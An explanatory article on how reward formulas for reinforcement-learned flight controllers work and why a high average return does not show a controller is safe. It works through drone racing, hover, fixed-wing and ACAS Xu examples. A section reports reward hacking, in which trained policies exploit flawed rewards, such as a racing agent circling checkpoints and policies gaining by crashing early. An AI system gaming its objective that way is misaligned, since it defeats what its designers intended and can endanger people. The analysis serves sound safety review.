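# Reward scores and verified safety in learned flight controllers

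## How a flight controller is learned from reward

A flight controller is software that turns an aircraft's sensor measurements into commands for its motors, control surfaces or pilot. Engineers traditionally write it by hand, as equations whose constants they adjust until the aircraft flies well. Reinforcement learning replaces much of that work. The engineer writes a formula that gives the aircraft's behaviour a score, called the reward, at each moment, and a training program adjusts a neural network over many simulated flights until the rewards are high. The finished network is the policy, a rule that turns measurements into commands.

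Drones with such controllers have beaten human champions in races, and at least one maker of larger aircraft has tried the method. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) came out of Turkish Aerospace's concept projects for the Hurjet, a jet trainer. Anyone deciding whether such a controller may fly will encounter the reward early, because it shaped the controller's behavior and because developers often list it among their results. They need to know how the reward is calculated to judge how much it tells them.

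### The training loop

In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to fly a racing drone around a course of gates using an onboard camera. Their simulator tracks the drone's state, meaning everything that affects what happens next: position, velocity, tilt, rate of rotation, the speed of each propeller, the camera's mounting angle, physical constants such as drag, and random disturbances. The policy observes only a 64-by-64-pixel mask that marks the gates in the camera image, the measured rotation rates and propeller speeds, and a short list of where the upcoming gates are.

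The policy uses this to compute a command, which here is four numbers between 0 and 1, one for the power of each motor. The simulator applies the equations of motion to compute the next state, and the reward formula scores the change. The drone earns five points for every metre it moves closer to the next gate. It also earns up to 30 points for passing through a gate, with the full 30 at the centre and none at the edge. A small penalty is subtracted for spinning fast. This loop repeats 90 times a second.

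An episode is one flight from start to finish. It ends early if the drone hits a gate or lands too fast or too steeply tilted. In this design, a crash carries no separate penalty, but the drone misses the reward it would have received by flying on.

Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions (the commands), the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and command. A drone's state should therefore include more than its position, since two drones at the same point may be moving in opposite directions. When the policy receives only an observation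 rather than the full state, the process is "partially observable", and the policy needs some memory to make up for what the sensors miss. The SkyDreamer network carries such a memory from step to step.

Training does not aim at the reward of any single step. It aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, in which each later reward counts for a little less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

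Suppose the drone moves 10 cm closer to the gate in one step, another 10 cm in the next, and then flies through the centre. Leaving out the spin penalty, the three rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 30. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 30 = 25.25. With the factor of 0.997 that Verraest and colleagues chose, it is 30.82. If the drone clips the frame instead, the last reward is zero, the episode ends, and the return is about 1.

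The discount factor determines how far ahead consequences matter. With a factor of 0.997 and 90 steps a second, a reward one second away keeps 76% of its value and a reward ten seconds away keeps 7%. If a command makes a crash likely ten seconds later, that risk therefore reduces the command's return very little.

No two simulated flights are alike, because the training program draws the starting position, the disturbances and the drone's physical constants at random. What the program tries to raise is therefore the expected return, the average of G over all those draws:

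$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ is the command at step t. Training takes place in a simulator because an untrained network crashes the aircraft almost at once, and a simulated crash damages no hardware.

Several algorithms can adjust the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) runs a batch of episodes with some randomness in the commands, then makes the commands that did better than predicted more likely. It also limits how far the policy can change at each update, which keeps learning stable (*Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM*, 2025). Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, and it adds a bonus for varied commands so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. SkyDreamer uses another type of algorithm, which first learns a predictive model of the simulator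 and then trains the policy on flights predicted by that model, each lasting 16 steps, or about 0.18 seconds. All these methods aim to maximise expected return, apart from additions such as SAC's bonus.

### Where in the aircraft the policy acts

Learned controllers differ widely in how much of the aircraft's control the network takes over. *VLN on the Fly* (2026) describes the conventional arrangement as a chain. A planner supplies target positions. A position controller turns them into a desired velocity, a velocity controller turns that into a tilt, an attitude controller turns the tilt into a rate of rotation, and a rate controller sets the motors. Engineers tune every link to the drone's mass, inertia, motors and thrust limits.

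A policy that issues motor commands replaces the lower-level controllers. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, trained one with PPO for drone racing. It has only three layers of 64 neurons, runs 500 times a second on the drone's own flight controller, and can change a motor command from zero to full within 2 milliseconds. They removed the conventional inner controller partly because it behaves unpredictably when the motors are near their limits, but this leaves no conventional controller between the network and the propellers.

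A body-rate policy outputs a total thrust and three rates of rotation, and an ordinary controller works out what each motor must do. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, used such a policy to fly a quadrotor through tilted gaps with 5 cm to spare on either side. They capped the commanded rotation at 6 radians per second and the commanded thrust at about twice the acceleration of gravity, so the commands stay within those limits whatever the network outputs.

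A policy may also work at a higher level, giving guidance and leaving the flying to another controller. In *SWIFT-Nav* (Ji, Bamdad and Cruz, 2025), the network proposes five short-range waypoints, a checking routine tests the path between them for collisions and clearance, and a simple line-following controller flies the path. The network is active only near obstacles; elsewhere the drone flies straight towards its goal. Ji and colleagues tested the system in simulation.

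At the highest level of control, the policy only issues advisories. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) presents a policy that chooses among three speed advisories (speed up by 5 knots, slow down by 5 knots, or hold) and receives a large penalty in training for a near mid-air collision.

Any safety claim depends on the level at which the network acts. A network that drives the motors must keep the aircraft stable at every instant, and its outputs can vary continuously. An advisory network is far easier to analyse because it chooses from a short list of outputs, but the aircraft's safety then also depends on the pilot or autopilot that carries out the advice.

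### ACAS Xu

The best-studied networks in this field work at the advisory level. ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of an impending mid-air collision and recommend a manoeuvre. The horizontal version takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

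Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how the designers arrived at the rules. They set up collision avoidance as a Markov decision process whose reward consists of penalties, a large one for reaching a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The transition probabilities allow for random accelerations by the intruder and for a slow response by the pilot. Dynamic programming then solves the problem backwards. It starts from states at the moment of possible collision, where the outcome is plain, and works back one time step after another, giving each advisory *a* in each state *s* a score:

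$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

In words, the score is the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that may follow, assuming the best choice from there on. In flight the system looks up the scores for its current state and issues the advisory with the highest. (Where a description counts penalties as positive numbers, the lowest wins.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a score subtracts 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for an alert. If a turn would cut the chance of collision from 1% to 0.1%, the expected score is −10 without an alert and −2 with one, so the system alerts. If a turn would cut the chance from 0.05% to 0.01%, the expected scores are −0.5 and −1.1, so the system gives no alert, even though the turn would cut the risk to a fifth. The system is working as designed, because the designers want few nuisance alerts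 and the penalties express how much risk they will accept to avoid them. Katz and colleagues show a more extreme case in a simplified example with only three options: climb, descend and no advisory. In a small region just before impact, neither manoeuvre can prevent the collision, and the optimal choice is no advisory.

The resulting table was too large for older certified avionics, which would need something under 120 megabytes. Even after the designers had thinned it out by a factor of 180, it held scores for five advisories at each of 120 million grid points, or 600 million numbers in more than 2 gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes, a reduction of about 1,000-fold. The best and second-best advisories often score almost the same, so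 even a tiny error can swap them. With an ordinary error measure, the network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. This rose to 90–94% when they put a heavier penalty on errors that tend to change which advisory scores highest.

A single large network took 50 times as long to run as the table lookup. Julian and colleagues therefore split the task among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Those two quantities select the network, and the other five are its inputs. Their networks each have six hidden layers of 45 neurons. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes a version with 50 neurons per layer.

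Dynamic programming calculated the ACAS Xu table from a known model, without trial and error, and supervised regression then fitted the networks to the table. Katz and colleagues treat deep reinforcement learning as a separate technique that avoids the grid but is often brittle. ACAS Xu and the racing drones share a mathematical framework in which a designer reduces everything that matters to one number and an optimiser finds the policy with the best expected total. The question of what a good total proves therefore applies to both.

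Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters and counted near mid-air collisions, alerts and reversals, rather than relying on the scores. The first set of 45 networks had a near-collision rate of 1.85 per 10,000 encounters, about a quarter higher than the table's 1.47. After two changes to the training data and targets, the rate fell to 1.45, slightly better than the table, though the networks reversed their advice somewhat more often. Because the networks are small and have a clearly defined task, they became a standard test case for mathematical proof, from *Reluplex* (2017) to *MUC-G4* (2025).

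### Three uses of one number

In practice, people use the reward as a training signal, as a measure for comparing policies, and as evidence that a controller is fit to fly. They switch between these uses without saying so, even though the reward must meet very different requirements for each.

A reward used for training can be crude, or full of terms that nobody cares about in themselves, as long as the resulting policy flies well. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) trained controllers for a small fixed-wing drone on a reward with nine tracking terms and penalties for harsh control inputs. They compared the finished policies by how far the aircraft strayed from its path, not by reward, over 1,000 simulated episodes per test set. When the rudder fluttered, a kind of failure absent from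 training, the aircraft strayed by as much as 160 m with a standard network but stayed within 30 m with the better designs. A reviewer can compare these distances with the width of a flight corridor, which is not possible with a return because it is not measured in metres.

Researchers still commonly use reward to measure performance. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) reports average total reward for its learned policies, and Ji and colleagues list a higher reward among their system's improvements. This is reasonable when the policies share the same reward formula, simulator and starting conditions, because a higher average then means more of whatever the formula counts. The comparison fails if the formulas differ. Bahnam and colleagues took six networks with different reward weights to their competition, which put the returns on different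 scales, and compared the networks by completion time and success rate.

Fitness to fly is a separate claim that, under stated operating conditions, the aircraft will not do certain things, or will do them no more often than an agreed rate. Outperforming a rival policy does not establish this, and neither does success in simulation. Bahnam and colleagues found that simulated completion times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates were a less reliable guide to real crashes. Marzari and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. A high average return is often the first result a developer can show, which raises the question of whether it gives any good reason to believe the controller is safe.

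## Reading a flight reward term by term

A return is the sum of the rewards at each step, so reviewers can find out what it measures by examining the terms of the reward formula. For each term, they need to know roughly how many points it adds or removes per step and what the aircraft must do to change that. They also need to identify hazards that have no term. This takes little more than arithmetic, and reviewers should do it before comparing scores.

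### The racing reward in numbers

Written as a formula, the SkyDreamer racing reward of Verraest and colleagues is

$$r_t = 5\,(d_{t-1}-d_t) \;-\; p_t \;+\; 30\,g_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the next gate in metres, and $g_t$ is the gate term, between 0 and 1 at the step when the drone passes a gate and zero at all others. The rotation penalty is

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\min(\Omega_t,\,17)}-1}{2\cdot 90\cdot 10^5}$$

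where $\Omega_t$ adds up the absolute roll, pitch and yaw rates in radians per second, and 90 is the number of steps per second.

A drone flying straight at a gate at 20 m/s covers 22 cm per step and earns about 1.1 points. If it also rotates at 10 rad/s, it loses only about 0.001 points. The loss then rises steeply, to 0.18 at 15 rad/s, 0.49 at 16 and 1.34 at 17, and it cancels all the progress reward at about 16.8 rad/s. The penalty is capped, so a drone tumbling at 30 rad/s loses no more per step than one rotating at 17. Verraest and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the gyroscope within its range and the camera image sharp, and the cap hardly interferes with that purpose.

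Flying through the centre of a gate earns the same reward as 6 m of progress, and flying through halfway between the centre and the edge earns the same as 3 m. Invisible extra gates just in front of and behind each real one give the same reward, so a clean pass earns it more than once.

The formula has no terms for people, other aircraft, obstacles other than gates, or motor temperature. Because it omits motor temperature, policies trained on this reward tended to switch the motors between fully on and fully off, which works in simulation but overheats or burns out real motors. Verraest and colleagues fixed this by adding a smoothness term to the training loss, the quantity the algorithm minimises when it adjusts the network, rather than to the reward. The return therefore does not measure how much a policy strains the motors.

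The only penalty for a crash is the loss of the rewards that would have followed it. The gate term is close to zero just inside the frame, so a narrow pass and a collision score almost the same at that step. A drone that would have kept earning 1.1 points per step, discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step, loses about 1.1 / 0.003 = 370 points by crashing. This equals the reward for 74 m of progress, and the loss is somewhat larger when gate rewards are included.

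That may strongly deter crashes, but it also sets a rate at which the policy should trade safety for time. Suppose a tighter line through a gate brings all later rewards forward by a tenth of a second, or nine steps. With a discount factor of 0.997 per step, this gain is worth 1 − 0.997⁹, or 2.7%, of those later rewards. The tighter line therefore raises the expected return as long as it adds less than 2.7 percentage points to the chance of crashing. A racing team might accept that added risk, but an operator flying over a town would not.

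### The same hazards in hover and fixed-wing rewards

In a reward for hovering, the aircraft earns points for being in the right place. Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, trained a small quadrotor in simulation to settle at a height of 1 m. Their baseline reward is

$$R = 0.05 + 0.25\left(0.6e^{-0.5h^2}+0.4e^{-20h^2}\right) + 0.25e^{-4z^2} + 0.1e^{-v^2} + 0.15e^{-0.5\theta^2} - 0.1\lVert\Delta a\rVert^2$$

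with *h* the horizontal error and *z* the height error in metres, *v* the speed, θ the error in orientation and Δ*a* the change in the motor commands since the last step. The horizontal error appears in two exponentials because a wide one gives the policy some guidance from far away, while a narrow one rewards the last few centimetres. A perfect hover earns 0.80 points per step, 100 times a second.

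The height term penalizes errors above and below the target equally. A drone 80 cm too high and a drone 80 cm too low each lose 0.23 points per step, although the low one is only 20 cm from the floor. Only the rule that ends the episode below 10 cm takes the floor into account.

Fixed-wing aircraft can stall, a hazard that quadrotors do not have. If the angle at which the wing meets the air (the angle of attack) is too steep, the flow separates and lift collapses. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a small aircraft trained to chase and intercept another drone. Apart from a common scale factor, the aircraft earns up to 1 point per step for closing in and up to 0.4 for keeping the target centred in its camera, and loses up to 2 for an angle of attack above 10°.

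The paper gives two values for the constant that shapes this penalty, −3 beside the formula and −5 in the list of coefficients, so a reviewer can't be sure how large the penalty is at a given angle. At 25°, which the team regarded as a conservative stall limit, it is 1.25 points with one value and 1.56 with the other. Both exceed the maximum reward for progress, but the angle at which the penalty cancels that reward shifts from about 21° to 17°. Only the training code can show which value was used to train the policy.

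| | Racing | Hover | Fixed-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for doing the task | 1.1 per step at 20 m/s | up to 0.80 per step | up to 1.0 per step for closing in |
| Near the ground | episode ends below 0.5 m if the drone sinks faster than 1 m/s or tilts beyond 60° | episode ends below 10 cm | episode ends below 10 m |
| Fast rotation | costs up to 1.34 per step | episode ends above a limit | costs up to 2.1 per step |
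| Stall | does not apply | does not apply | costs up to 2.0 per step; episode ends at 60° |
| Abrupt commands | no cost in the reward | cost up to 1.6 per step | cost up to 1.2 per step |
| Separate crash penalty | none | none | none |

### What ending an episode is worth

None of these three rewards subtracts anything for a crash. Their designers rely on the end of the episode, and its effect depends on the rewards it cuts off. If *C* is any explicit crash penalty, $\bar r$ the average reward per step that the aircraft would otherwise have received, and *n* the number of steps left, then

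$$\text{cost of a crash} = C + \bar r\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

When the average reward per step, $\bar r$, is positive, crashing lowers the return even if the crash penalty *C* is zero, because the aircraft stops collecting reward. When $\bar r$ is negative, crashing prevents further losses, so a policy that crashes sooner earns a higher return unless *C* is large enough to offset the losses avoided.

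Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, guarded against this in a simple test problem. A motor must keep a pendulum upright for 200 steps, and the episode ends early if the pendulum leans by more than one radian. The original reward, $-(\theta^2+0.1\omega^2+0.001u^2)$, only subtracts points, for lean ($\theta$), rotation speed ($\omega$) and motor effort ($u$). A clumsy controller that kept the pendulum up but lost 0.5 points per step would total −100. A controller that let the pendulum fall after ten steps, losing 1 point at each, would score higher, with −10. Hamilton and colleagues added 5 to every step, which makes most step rewards positive. The totals become 900 and 40, so the controller that keeps the pendulum upright now scores higher.

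Adding a constant to the reward at each step would change nothing in a task that never ends early, because every policy would receive the same extra amount. When episodes can end early, the constant becomes a bonus for survival. *cc-DRL (2024)*, on the control of a quadrotor that changes shape in flight, describes how such a bonus loses influence during training. At first, the survival reward and the crash penalty drive most of the learning. Once the drone lasts whole episodes, the survival total is constant and the crash penalty is zero, so neither affects training any more. A large part of a finished policy's return may therefore be points that every surviving policy collects.

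Positive step rewards also create an incentive to delay finishing the task. An interceptor could follow its target at a fixed distance and collect 0.4 points per step for keeping it in view. To counter this, van Hamersveld and colleagues added an interception bonus of 0.5 points for every remaining step, which is more than the aircraft could earn by continuing to follow.

Episodes also end when time runs out, even if the policy has done nothing wrong. Training software can then add a prediction of the rewards that would have followed, so that the policy doesn't lose them because of the cut-off. If the software did the same after a crash, the policy would no longer lose future rewards by crashing.

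Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether ending the episode is enough to teach a policy to avoid a hazard. Verraest and colleagues found that a penalty for hitting gates hindered learning and brought no benefit over simply ending the flight. Van Hamersveld and colleagues at first ended episodes when the angle of attack passed 25°, but many episodes were lost to stalls and the policy did not learn to avoid them. Because a wing needs some angle of attack to produce lift, they then penalised the angle only above a threshold. The results probably differ because the racing drone already had a graded warning in the gate reward, which shrinks as the drone nears the frame, while the fixed-wing aircraft had no such warning until the penalty was added.

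Training also doesn't cover what happens after an episode ends. The interceptor's simulated episodes stopped at the moment of interception, so its actions after that point were never rewarded or penalised. In test flights against a virtual target, the aircraft flew through the target, kept going, and made an aggressive manoeuvre to get it back into view.

### Reward shaping

For many tasks, the reward that matches the goal most closely would be a point for success and nothing otherwise. Policies rarely learn from it, because an untrained network almost never succeeds and so gets no information about what to change. Cao, Zhou and Li (2026) met this problem in *ASTER* with a quadrotor that carries a load on a cable and must pass through waypoints upside down. The quadrotor earned points only if it crossed within 75 cm of the waypoint and within 25° of the required orientation. When every training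 episode began in an ordinary hover, the return stayed near zero. Cao and colleagues solved this by starting 90% of episodes in states that they had calculated backwards from the waypoint.

More often, designers add rewards for partial success. This is reward shaping, and the progress term in drone racing is a typical case. One form of it is provably harmless. Give every state *s* a score Φ(*s*), such as minus the distance to the goal, and add to each step's reward

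$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over an episode these additions cancel in pairs. If Φ is taken to be zero after the episode ends, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy gets the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

SkyDreamer's progress term looks like this but lacks the factor γ, and a drone that crashes keeps the reward for its progress. If it flies 30 m towards a gate and hits the frame, it keeps about 150 points before discounting, while a drone that hovers safely at the start gets none. Under the harmless form, both would receive the same total. Progress is therefore part of what this policy optimises, which suits a race. A reviewer should check whether a term is neutral even if its designer calls it shaping.

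Shaping can reduce crashes. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Time-optimal Flight in Cluttered Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated racing drone with a reward term that subtracts points for each nearby obstacle, about 0.02 per step at 1 m. The drone crashed in 1.96% of 1,000 flights through a forest without the term and in none with it. On a second course, it had no crashes with or without the term. Both results come from the obstacle layouts used in training. Xiao and colleagues also trained a policy with the term on 100 varied layouts, and it still crashed in a third of its flights through a denser forest not used in training.

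The drawback of shaping is that the return mixes reward for the goal with reward for following the shaping terms' hints. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving (2021)* discusses making the shaping temporary as one remedy, so that by the end of training the policy is trained on the intended reward alone.

### Crash penalties and smoothness terms

An explicit crash penalty is easy for anyone to read and does not depend on how well the aircraft was doing beforehand. Its weight is hard to choose, because the same weight can discourage flying at the start of training and still be too light to refine the behaviour at the end. With Xiao and colleagues' values, a collision loses 30 points and each metre of progress earns 1 point. A beginner that crashes after 10 m ends with −20 points and would do better not to move, while a skilled policy that crashes once every 1,000 m loses only 3% of what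 it earns.

Some designers therefore keep the crash penalty low so that the vehicle gathers experience. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* argues against this, because the right weight depends on the skill of the current policy and generally has to rise as the policy improves. A weight that suited early training poorly reflects how bad a crash is, and even a large penalty only lowers the reward for crashing, without guaranteeing that the policy avoids it.

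Rewards include smoothness terms because commands that work in a simulator can damage real hardware, as happened with SkyDreamer's motors. But Lagos Suarez and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty on changes in command, combined with the limits on rotation speed, leaves the drone hovering well away from its target, because it needs those changes to correct its position.

The usual formula also barely penalises some of the behaviour it seems to discourage. Van Hamersveld and colleagues penalise the square of the change in each command. Swinging the rudder from one stop to the other loses 0.375 points if done in a single step, but only 0.0375 in total if spread over ten steps, a fifth of a second. The aircraft can earn up to 10 points for closing in. Their policy did swing the rudder back and forth, in simulation and in real flight. The small penalty doesn't explain why the policy adopted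 this motion, and they tested several explanations, including better range estimates and braking, without confirming any.

### Checks before trusting a score

A useful first step is to calculate the sign of the typical step reward at several points of a flight, because it can change. An earlier hover reward, from *Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues, 2025), gives the drone about 85 points per step on target. When the drone flies level and steadily elsewhere in the permitted area, it gets 45 − 20*T* per step, where *T* is the distance from the target in metres plus the heading error in radians. This is negative when *T* exceeds 2.25. A drone that starts 2 m away and faces backwards gets about −58 per step, and the episode ends without further penalty if it tilts beyond 15°. If the software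 treats this as a true ending, a policy that has not yet found the target gains by tipping the drone over.

Training on the full task failed even after 100 million steps. Training in three stages succeeded. The first stage began 1 m below the target, where the step reward is about +25. Lagos Suarez and colleagues credit the gradual increase in difficulty, but the change in the reward's sign may also have helped.

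The next step is to convert a crash into units of progress. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* does this for published driving rewards by calculating the kilometres per collision at which driving and staying parked score the same, then compares the results with the records of teenage and drunk drivers. The same calculation can be applied to flight rewards. The reward used by Xiao and colleagues breaks even at one crash per 30 m, about half the length of their forest course. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight (2026)*, a crash subtracts 4 points in two versions of a racing reward, but a gate adds 1 point in one version and 4 in the other, so a crash cancels four gates in the first and one in the second. SkyDreamer's formula has no break-even point, since flying a metre and crashing scores higher than hovering.

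Penalties should also be compared with one another. Cao and colleagues subtract 10 points when the drone or its load leaves the permitted space, and 3 points for every hundredth of a second that the load is above the rotors, where the cable could tangle. After four hundredths of a second with the load above the rotors, the drone has lost 12 points, more than it would have lost by leaving the permitted space immediately. Staying is worthwhile only because the drone can still earn up to 25 points for each remaining waypoint.

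The final check is to list the hazards of the planned operation with the penalty per step for each, then look for hazards with no penalty and penalties that stop growing. *E2E-Fly (2026)*, which includes a guide to writing quadrotor rewards, recommends an obstacle penalty scaled by the speed of approach. This penalty encourages braking in time, but it is zero for a drone flying alongside a wall a few centimetres away.

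In Marquis and Farhood's fixed-wing reward, the penalty for position error levels off as the error grows. Each position axis adds $0.5e^{-0.37x}$ points per step, where *x* is the error in metres. At 10 m, about 0.01 points remain. The reward changes by less than a hundred-thousandth of a point per step between 30 m and 160 m, the errors that separated their better policies from the standard network when the rudder fluttered.

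## Why a high return does not establish safety

Suppose a developer offers two policies for the same delivery drone and reports only their average returns. Policy A earns 300 points on a normal flight, but in 2% of its flights it crashes after earning 150. Policy B flies more slowly, never crashes and always earns 280. The numbers are invented, but the ranking follows from them:

$$0.98 \times 300 + 0.02 \times 150 = 297$$

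Policy A's average return is 17 points higher than Policy B's, although A crashes once in fifty flights. A scores 130 points less than B when it crashes, but it more than makes up for this by scoring 20 points more on each of the other 49 flights.

An explicit crash penalty can reverse the order. Let *p* be A's crash rate and *C* the penalty. Each crash then costs A the penalty plus the 150 points it would still have earned, and B overtakes A when

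$$p\,(C+150) > 20, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad C > \frac{20}{p}-150$$

If A crashes in 2% of flights, the penalty must exceed 850 points for A to score below B. If A crashes in only 0.1% of flights, the penalty must exceed 19,850, and for one crash in a million flights it must be almost 20 million. No single penalty puts every crashing policy below B. A developer who sets the penalty at 850 accepts, perhaps without noticing, any crash rate below 2% in exchange for 20 extra points per flight.

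A reviewer who knows the crash penalty *C* still can't work out the crash rate from the average return. When *C* is exactly 850, the policy that never crashes and the one that crashes once every fifty flights both average 280 points.

### Rare crashes and late crashes

Large penalties also make the average hard to measure. If the version of A that crashes in 0.1% of flights has a crash penalty of 19,850, both policies have a true average of 280. When a developer tests A on 1,000 flights, there is a 37% chance of no crash, which gives a measured average of 300 and puts A well ahead of B. One crash gives an average of 280, and two give 260. Training has the same problem, since most batches of simulated flights contain no crash and only reward A for its speed.

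Reporting the spread of the returns is of limited help in judging safety. The original policy A, with a 2% crash rate and no penalty, has a standard deviation of 21 points, but changing wind could produce the same spread in a policy that never crashes.

Discounting further weakens the penalty for commands given well before the crash. At SkyDreamer's discount factor and step rate, 850 points shrink to 57 over ten seconds. Training therefore gives the policy a strong incentive to learn last-moment avoidance, but a much weaker one to avoid entering a narrow valley or flying on with a weak battery, when the consequences come later. A discount factor of 0.9997 would preserve 76% of the penalty over ten seconds, but each return would depend on many more random events, which usually slows learning.

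### Reward hacking

All of this assumes that the formula charges for the crash. If it omits or underprices something people care about, training can find behaviour that scores well and that nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, treat the written reward $\hat r$ as a proxy for a true reward *r*, which the designer has in mind but cannot fully write down. With $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and a star for the best policy under a given reward, the proxy is misspecified when

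$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_{r})$$

The inequality means that the policy with the highest return under the proxy has a lower return under the true reward than the best possible policy. The developer reports $J_{\hat r}$, the return under the proxy, which does not appear in the inequality. Even a very high $J_{\hat r}$ does not limit how far the policy falls below the best possible true return.

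One racing program learned to circle through the same checkpoints to collect points instead of finishing the race. In a traffic task, a reward for high average speed can lead cars to block motorway on-ramps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute such cases to designers who misjudge how small rewards add up or fail to foresee which actions will earn the most. SkyDreamer's early policies, which issued damaging motor commands, are a mild example from flight.

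Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose correcting the proxy reward instead of learning a new one from scratch. Their method pairs flights (or other trajectories) from the current policy with ones from a reference policy, and uses judgements of which is better in each pair to learn a correction that is added to the proxy. It favours corrections that lower rewards the proxy had set too high. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. A mathematical model of human preferences supplied the judgements in these experiments. The method is also harder to apply to flight safety because the correction depends on the behaviour in the sampled pairs, which will rarely include a crash that happens once in a thousand flights.

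### Can one number express a safety goal?

A better reward formula can fix a particular omission, but reinforcement learning researchers have long disputed whether a formula can always express what people want. The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, arguing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They held that one number can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and risk aversion. If they are right, the only problem with policy A is that somebody chose the wrong weights.

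Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a weighted sum can reach only some of the best compromises. For example, a third drone policy, M, averages 286 points before any crash penalty and crashes in 1% of flights. An operator who tolerates a crash rate of at most 1% would choose M, because A crashes too often and B earns less. But no crash penalty gives M the highest average score, because M beats A only if the penalty exceeds 1,100 points and beats B only if it is below 600.

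Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a single number cannot, in general, represent strict priorities such as "avoid crashes first, then save time". They say separate scores are also more useful after an accident, because investigators can see which objective the policy put ahead of another. If the policy was trained on a single number, investigators can see only that its command had the highest score.

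*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and command, cannot express some safety objectives. If a rule ranks policies by combining several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the whole ranking only if a weighted sum of those rewards also does. The rule "reach a safety threshold, then maximise performance" fails this test except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold or none can exceed it.

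Many people would take a certain 5 points over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this risk aversion by applying a curve to the total, so that each additional point counts for less. Skalse and Abate also prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no new Markov reward can apply such a curve to the returns of all conceivable flights. It can only rescale the returns and shift them by a constant. This contradicts the claim by Silver and colleagues about risk aversion, although a suitable reward does exist in some environments where many of those flights can't occur.

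The third result covers requirements about what an aircraft *could* do. Skalse and Abate give the example of always being able to return to the start. A flight version is to stay within gliding distance of a landing site, whether or not the aircraft ever needs it. A designer can write a reward for this in one known environment by working out which states qualify, but no single reward expresses the requirement in every environment.

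*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and gives examples of each kind that no Markov reward captures. One example, adapted to flight, concerns a drone that crosses two zones. It may cross either zone fast, but crossing both fast overheats the battery. The designer regards the other three combinations as equally good. Without discounting, if slow–slow and fast–slow receive equal totals, speed in the first zone does not affect the reward. If slow–slow and slow–fast also receive equal totals, the same is true of the second zone. Fast–fast must then receive the same total as the other three.

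A designer can avoid this limit by accepting unequal totals for the three good combinations. A small bonus for slow flight in each zone then gives fast–fast the lowest total. Including the battery's temperature in the state would also work, because the reward could then depend on it directly. For finite problems, Abel and colleagues provide algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

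*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds, with a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The paper uses five axioms about preferences. One governs how preferences behave when an experience is delayed, and two others are directly relevant to safety.

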